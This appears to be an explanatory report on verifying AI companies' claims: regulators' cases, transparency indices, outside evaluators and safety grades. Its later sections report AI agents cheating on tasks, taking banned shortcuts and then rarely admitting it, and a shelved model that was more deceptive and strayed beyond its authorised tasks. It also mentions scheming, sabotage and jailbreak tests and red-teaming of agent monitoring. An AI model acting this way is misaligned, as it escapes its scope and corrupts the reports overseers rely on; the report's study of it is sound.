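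If that is correct, Workado's tool failed for much the same reason that a sepsis model can fail on patients unlike those in its training data. A detector could be accurate on academic papers and nearly useless on blog posts. The FTC compared the tool's 53% accuracy to a coin toss, which is fair if the test contained similar numbers of human and AI texts. If people had written 90% of the texts, a tool that always answered "human" would have scored 90%. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also describes the test.

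The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. CyberScoop reports that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had no evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC also alleged that the company had inadequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. IntelliVision said that it had trained the software on millions of faces, but Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy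 and bias claims by FTC* reports that it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that test results from NIST undermined the company's claims.

The FTC didn't need to prove that the software was biased, because US law lets it act against advertising claims that a company can't substantiate. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is especially important for a claim of "zero" bias. A single reliable test that finds a difference between groups would disprove that claim, but a test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

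The FTC's order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025. It prohibits the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024), the company can claim a lack of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing". The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

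The evidence is thinnest for Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which are the same limit.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and said an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives no alternative error rate from the investigation. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said Paxton's announcement misrepresented the agreement. This case is therefore weaker evidence of a false claim than Workado's, where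 the complaint included a measured result.

Pieces paid no penalty but agreed to tell customers more about how to use its products and how they could cause harm. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must also explain what its advertised metrics mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though HIPAA Journal notes that it can end after one.

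An auditor would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The auditor would also need to know whether the rate counts errors per summary, per sentence or per fact, and who decides that an error is severe. Pieces had said it produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate were exactly 1 per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination, but if it were 1 per 100,000 sentences and each summary had 20 sentences, there would be about 1,080 severe hallucinations.

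## Pledges and transparency reports scored by outside researchers

Outsiders have nothing like a hospital's patient records for checking many of AI companies' promises, such as guarding their models against theft or warning competitors about new dangers. Researchers have instead searched for published evidence that companies keep their promises and scored what they found, so these scores are not audit results.

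In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July and the other eight in September. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

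### Turning eight commitments into 480 scores

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a passage from the original text. They scored 16 companies, which made 480 scores. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. The researchers ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

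Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But companies earned about half of the available points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The 75.6% rate is only about halfway between that and perfect agreement.

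Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children", which could mean stopping people from generating images of child abuse or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

The average score was 53% (another version of the paper gives 52%). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

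| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
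| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% is inflated because eight of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them four points by default. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%, and Anthropic's score from 80% to 77%.

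The total score also favours companies that publish a lot. Every indicator counts equally, so seven of the 30 points are for public reporting and two are for rewarding outsiders.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because membership alone could earn a company two points for sharing information, or about seven of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

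### One commitment, from wording to score

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to protect the weights of their proprietary and unreleased models, and Wang and colleagues divided that promise into three indicators.

| What the companies promised | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
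|---|---|---|
| To keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Security measures for the weights themselves, since general cloud security didn't count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| To set up "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| To limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights, since limits on access to data or code didn't count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

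The companies earned eight of the 48 available points, or 17%. Eleven of them earned none. (The paper is inconsistent about one of the eleven, the data-analysis company Palantir. The text gives it zero, but the charts give it all three points, which would raise the average to 23%.)

Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't say that it restricted access to the weights. It would be surprising if a company with an insider risk programme let all its staff copy the weights. The zero was based on the policy's wording, and one more sentence might have changed it.

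### What a zero means

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them.

If Larkfield restricted access to its weights and monitored for insider threats but published nothing about either, it would score zero out of three. A competitor that published a description of all three protections but never set up its insider-threat programme would score three, and nobody could discover the mistake from public documents.

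Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep promises without showing it, but argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, companies must be able to disclose something without weakening security. That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but it doesn't show that the silent companies have poor security. The promise is also a poor fit for some companies. Meta and IBM, which both scored zero, let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so they have less to protect than OpenAI does, though they still need to guard unreleased models.

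A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction when the company would have a reason to disclose what it does. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, and publishing the terms wouldn't help a thief. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of them fairly likely had no such scheme for their AI systems.

A company can also miss a point by disclosing too little detail. Adobe said it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but earned no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. The tests may have been thorough or very narrow.

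Some companies published their own accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with them. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Meta cited its published material about its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing. The researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosures, though Meta earned most of the information-sharing points in other ways.

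These are the study's most direct comparisons of a company's self-assessment with an outsider's. Meta and the researchers disagreed about what the company's promise meant. Salesforce might have settled its case by publishing the scope of its programme. Wang and colleagues present these cases as examples, so we can't tell from them how often companies overstate their compliance.

The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers also wrote that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Neither a point nor a zero therefore measures a company's conduct as a whole.

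### Asking companies to fill in the gaps

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can use directly or build into other products. Since 2024, its researchers have questioned developers directly, in case some had not disclosed information only because nobody had asked the right question.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 concern how people use it and what effects it has. One indicator covers how much computing power the final training run used, and another covers whether the developer has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

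The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report addressing every indicator: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public material to write reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part and received no score.

Two researchers scored each report and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. They then sent every company its draft scores, including those that hadn't written a report, and gave them a week to respond. Many had long email exchanges with the researchers or asked for meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19.

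Companies gained about one point for every two answers they revised, so the scorers didn't accept every revision. (A few scores also changed because the researchers applied their criteria more consistently.) But a company could still add about ten points by corresponding with the researchers, without changing how it builds or tests its models.

Knowing how often the scorers rejected what companies submitted would allow a more direct comparison of self-reporting and outside judgement. Wan and colleagues don't give that rate in the main text of their paper, but some of their other figures allow a rough upper limit for two companies. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and its final score was 39. If none of those 33 earned a point, then 28 of its other 67 answers (42%) earned nothing. Google acknowledged the same for 30 indicators and scored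 41, so on the same assumption 29 of its other 70 answers (41%) earned nothing. Some of these answers may have been blank, so the true rejection rates could be much lower.

### Who scored 95 and who scored 14

Companies scored an average of 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about what goes into their models, earning an average of 9.2 of the 34 points in that category. They averaged 13.8 of 30 points for disclosures about the models themselves and 17.8 of 36 for disclosures about the models' use and effects.

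The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The companies that wrote reports may have been more open to begin with, so Wan and colleagues looked separately at six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use. Writing a report can't raise a company's score much on these, because the researchers could have found the evidence themselves. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six compared with 3.5, but the gap was much smaller. Companies seem to have a good deal of information that they will disclose when asked but that an outsider would otherwise count as missing.

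Outsiders also miss information that companies have already published. For the six companies without reports, the researchers, who are experts in this work, spent weeks searching and then had an AI agent repeat the search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. Wang and colleagues also supplemented their own reading with an AI search tool, but some of their zeros probably reflect documents that nobody found.

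The Index also provides a partial check on the low scores for protecting weights. Eight of its 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the Index. That supports the idea that companies can have real precautions they haven't disclosed. However, of the 11 companies that had scored zero on this commitment, the Index includes only IBM and Meta, whose subscores imply that IBM disclosed its measures and Meta didn't. We still know little about the other nine.

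### Why a full report can still be wrong

A company earns a point in the Index by disclosing enough information, whether or not the information is reassuring. IBM published its model's scores on seven kinds of harm, including deception and leaks of personal information, and would have met the requirement even if the scores had been worse. A transparency index shouldn't penalise a company for admitting a problem, but because the points reward disclosure, IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are safer or fairer than Google's.

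The scorers judge whether an answer is sufficient, but only an evaluator with inside access could check a company's records to find out whether it is true. Suppose Larkfield reports that it pays all its data workers at least $20 an hour, but a contractor has been paying some of them $8. The false answer might still earn the point, and Larkfield's managers might not know it is false.

Accurate disclosures can also give very different impressions. Meta estimated that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, based on the electricity supply where the training took place. It also reported zero emissions under a second method, which accounts for its purchases of clean and renewable energy. Meta published both figures, so readers can choose between them. A company that published only the second could appear to have trained a large model with no emissions, without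 saying anything false.

Companies can also learn to write their reports to suit the scorers. The 2025 Index was the first to give companies an example of a good answer to each question, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. Some of the difference between IBM and its competitors may reflect how much effort each put into the report, rather than how much each was willing to reveal. Following clear instructions is not improper, and such instructions make reports easier to compare.

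### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that the average score fell by 17 points from the previous edition, in May 2024. The questions, the companies and the way the researchers collected information all changed between the two editions, so the drop alone doesn't show that the industry became much more secretive.

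Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from older questions, often making them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a general description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Four of the 13 companies were new to the Index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged about 22 points, which lowered the overall average. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about five or six points on average, roughly a third of the drop in the overall average. Most of the questions changed between editions, so even these nine companies' scores are not directly comparable.

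All 14 companies in the 2024 edition of the Index wrote their own reports, but only seven of the 13 in the 2025 edition did. Stanford CRFM notes that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write one, down from 74%. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Since companies that write reports score much higher, some of the fall in scores reflects reduced cooperation with the Index, which is a different kind of decline in openness from removing information that used to be public.

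Companies did withhold some information they had previously given. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, partly because its flagship model in 2024 had downloadable weights and its flagship in 2025 didn't. IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points, even though the test had become harder. There is good evidence that some major developers disclosed less than before, but the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much less.

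### Developers' evaluations and everyone else's

The Index covers whether developers evaluate their models' risks, but goes into little detail about bias, privacy or other effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines these more closely. (Reuel also led the separate survey of executives at 1,000 companies.) It compares 186 reports that developers published with their model releases with 248 later sources, most of them by independent researchers.

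The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on up to seven topics. A source got 0 for reporting no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. On average, developers scored 0.77 and third parties scored 2.64.

| Topic | Developers' release reports that mentioned it | Third-party entries (one per model and source) |
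|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

The two averages aren't directly comparable. The researchers searched for third-party studies by topic, so a study of bias counted towards bias and didn't get a zero for ignoring privacy. But they scored each release report on all seven topics, including those it never mentioned. The search also favoured detailed work, because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards.

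A fairer comparison would leave out the topics that a release report didn't mention. The study's figures imply that release reports averaged about 0.56 across all seven topics and mentioned about a third of them, so they averaged around 1.7 on the topics they mentioned. Third parties still gave more detail, but excluding the unmentioned topics roughly halves the gap.

Unlike the hospital studies of Epic's sepsis model, these scores measure how fully each source described its tests. Reuel and colleagues didn't check whether the tests were sound or whether developers and third parties got the same results. A developer could score 3 for a detailed description of a poor test. The comparison shows who reports what, but not whether developers' reported results are accurate.

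Third parties can't fill every gap, either. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but outsiders can't find out how much electricity its training used, or what the developer paid the people who labelled its data, unless the developer or a supplier tells them. The researchers found no third-party evaluations of working conditions.

Developers' reporting has also declined in some areas. Reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. An omission is more revealing when a company used to report the information than when it has never measured it, because the company has already shown that it can produce it. The trend isn't uniform, though, as the average score across all topics fell to 0.28 for models released in the second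 quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third.

Some members of the research team had worked on models in the study, though the team applied the same procedure to every model. Kevin Klyman co-wrote all three scoring projects (this study, the Index and the study of the White House commitments), so their findings, which broadly agree that companies disclose too little, aren't fully independent.

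### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 to learn why developers report so little. Some described reporting little as a deliberate choice. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority at the time and was something "we downplay" given the political climate. Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad.

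Reputation could also explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. One interviewee said companies focus on toxic output because they already treat it as a risk to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance affect their public image less. If that is right, release reports are most detailed where a visible failure would embarrass the developer, which may not be where other people are harmed most.

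Other interviewees described obstacles that a willing developer would also face. They said that good tests don't exist for many of these topics, that designing new ones takes a lot of time, and that non-profits lack the staff. Some of the missing information belongs to other companies. To estimate emissions, a developer needs to know where its computing took place, because electricity causes more pollution in some places than in others. One interviewee said that some providers of computing power won't disclose the zip code of their data centre.

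## Outside evaluators at the leading AI companies

The developers of the most capable AI models often let government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms test a model before its release. These testers can see more than the developer publishes, so they can contradict its claims about how the model behaves, which people scoring public documents usually can't do. But the developer generally decides who tests the model, what they can see and how much of the result becomes public.

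### How a developer arranges a test

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, the developer and the outside evaluator negotiate a confidential contract that covers what the evaluator may test, for how long, and what it may publish. There are no standard terms, and regulators and the public rarely see the contracts. The evaluator might be METR or Apollo Research, two non-profits that test for dangerous abilities and deception, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

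With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model inputs and study its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). White-box access adds the model's weights and all its internal activity. An evaluator may also get training data, internal documents or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Most evaluators had only black-box access.

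Evaluators also had little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. Some lost part of that time to software faults, or had to discard results because the developer changed the model during the test.

Limits on the number of queries can also lead an outside evaluator and a developer to publish different results without either making a mistake. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. An evaluator limited to 5,000 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it, while a developer who does 100,000 runs is almost certain to see it.

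The results of outside evaluations usually appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Some system cards name the evaluators and summarise what they found, while others mention outside testing without saying who did it or how. Evaluators sometimes publish fuller reports of their own.

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer might not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, so they know these arrangements firsthand but also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

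Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable models.

### What four developers said about their testers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also sent the companies a survey that included questions about outside testing. Five replied. One, the Chinese company Z.ai, said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. The table combines the other four companies' answers with what FLI found in their system cards.

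| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | AISI | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Deloitte and others |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only version | Version without the relevant safety filters | Unreleased version, with its chain of thought | Helpful-only version |
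| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who may publish | Varies, but OpenAI must approve details of pre-release tests | Google publishes its own summary | AISI, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also publishes a summary | Not stated |

Outside evaluators had very limited access to models' chains of thought when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so AISI's access to Claude's chain of thought is a sign of progress. They also noted that Google DeepMind didn't usually name its evaluators, but by June the company had named three.

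Developers pay many of their outside evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, and listed only AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays outside testers, and both companies say payment never depends on the findings. METR decided not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

The timing of a test can limit its value even when the evaluator has good access. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using the model widely internally, so the results came too late to inform that decision. Meta said its outside tests came before any such internal use.

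Evaluators may also have tested a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told FLI that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations. The changes may have been harmless, but the model card summary didn't mention them. Google DeepMind noted this omission in the survey after choosing the answer that its documentation described all such changes.

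In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have no deadline for completing an audit.

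The same timetable gives the companies until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. A company could therefore hire an auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor might check, and it would write those standards itself.

Lawmakers are considering stricter arrangements. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the three main bills on advanced AI in Congress would rely on independent verification organisations. The third would place government evaluators inside the companies.

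### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards around its models, and both published their results that August in reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Anthropic's result is consistent with that explanation, but it suggests that a model can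 need a published safety assessment even if it isn't the developer's most capable.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more mistakes. The two companies could accept these results but weigh them differently when judging which model was more responsible.

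A competitor has the expertise to find flaws and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has reasons to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a company that is testing the competitor's models at the same time. Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence that it didn't simply favour its own models. However, each company used tests it had developed while working on its own models, so it may already have fixed the failures in them that those tests detect. The companies also tested models without some of their usual safeguards, so the results don't show how often the public products would have failed.

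### Outside reviews of risk reports

An evaluator can also review the developer's argument that a model is safe enough. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, for instance by secretly undermining their users' work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, but not completely negligible.

METR reviewed Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and information about how people used the models. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues note that METR also saw an unredacted version of relevant material, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Someone who reads only the public documents can't tell whether a company has removed a security detail or an embarrassing result.

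OpenAI invited criticism at an earlier stage. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Outside experts read drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes while the tests could still be improved. However, reviewers who help design an assessment are less independent when they later judge it.

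Some reviews still depend heavily on what the company tells the reviewer. When METR assessed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered how capable the company's future models might become, using OpenAI's private statements about its expectations and plans. Brundage and colleagues count this assessment as a step towards assessing whole companies, but place even the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

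OpenAI and Apollo, an outside tester, reached broadly similar conclusions about GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests found the model "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors, meaning it acted against people's intentions a little more often, but found no evidence of severe problems. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than in the models it used for comparison. However, Apollo tested a pre-release version, and the comparison models could also be risky. Its conclusion also comes from OpenAI's system card, where OpenAI has the final say over the contents.

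FLI looked for evidence that a developer had commissioned experts to check its dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of the results, which is a more demanding standard. It found none for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Anthropic's safety framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and METR had carried one out for earlier models. But one of FLI's reviewers wrote that the company had "no independent audit".

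In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI extended the monitoring to cover more of its work.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI's Index covers the companies more broadly but relies mainly on public evidence. For the July 2026 edition, FLI collected material on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harms that have already occurred. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

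Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. (FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its scorecard gives a C.) Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

In the survey, FLI asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. The answers can be compared directly with the companies' views of themselves.

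| Company | Its own answer | Experts' grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented | C |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B− |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C− |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ |
| Z.ai | Not yet published | D− |

Of the four companies with frameworks, Google DeepMind gave the most confident answer and OpenAI the least, but OpenAI got a higher grade than Google DeepMind. Both results can be true because the experts mainly judged what the frameworks contained, and a company can fully implement a weak framework, just as Larkfield could keep its promise to run one bias test a year. The experts criticised Google DeepMind's framework for not making clear who could stop a release and for having no audit mechanism.

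Nobody checked whether Google DeepMind had implemented everything. FLI acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. So although the Index's judges are experts, they score companies from the outside, with a survey as a supplement.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0, while the four that didn't averaged 0.58. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, cooperation itself may explain part of the gap. xAI, which had answered in every earlier edition, didn't this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, although the experts also criticised its risk assessments and the harm its Grok chatbot had caused.

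FLI's own views also influence the criteria. One indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by FLI that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If the experts weighted all the indicators equally within each area, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. That is too little to explain the large gaps between companies, but a company that opposes such a ban could reasonably object to the second indicator.

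The experts were most critical of changes to earlier promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. The changes also complicate comparisons over time, because a company can keep every current promise after removing the hardest ones.

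### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan, a security company, ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. It published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The table compares them with what the agents' developers had reported about earlier models, according to the evidence FLI collected.

| Model that Gray Swan tested | Runs with cheating | What the developer reported about an earlier model |
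|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessors, with no evidence of severe problems |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | The overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.7 was "very low" |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's alert threshold for misalignment |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than before |
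| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | As for Gemini 4 Neon |

The models and tests differ, so a high rate in the middle column doesn't show that the statement beside it was false. For example, Google's misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro measured whether the model could act stealthily and understand its own situation. A model could be bad at both and still cheat often in ways that are easy to spot, so a result "below the alert threshold" doesn't mean the model follows the rules.

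The two Google models also differ from each other far more than GPT-6.2 Astra differs from Claude Fable 5.2. A single rating for Google would hide this difference, and a customer who read only about Gemini 4 Neon would be badly misinformed about Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Other testers have found cheating in models from the developers with the lowest rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes AISI's tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, in which all five took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models acknowledged doing something wrong less than half the time, so a developer can't find out how often its model cheats by asking it.

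The AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to search the records for such behaviour, and treats its results as minimum estimates because that model could miss some cases. NIST similarly warns that the figures from its own search for cheating in old test records show what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. A rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in 0.8% of customers' tasks.

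OpenAI, the company that came first, also lists Gray Swan in its survey answers among the groups that tried to break through GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it offers to pay all such testers. This is a reason to want another laboratory to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

### A model that failed its developer's own tests

A developer's own tests can also produce results it doesn't want. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

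OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, which is better evidence of honest self-assessment than a favourable system card. Few companies would invent a failure like that. The episode shows that OpenAI's tests can find a serious problem and that its managers will sometimes act on the result.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model doesn't show how strict the standard is. Outsiders don't know how many other models came close to failing, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if a competitor had been about to overtake it. FLI's experts had pointed out in July that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, so the final decision to hold back a model rests with people who also want to sell it.

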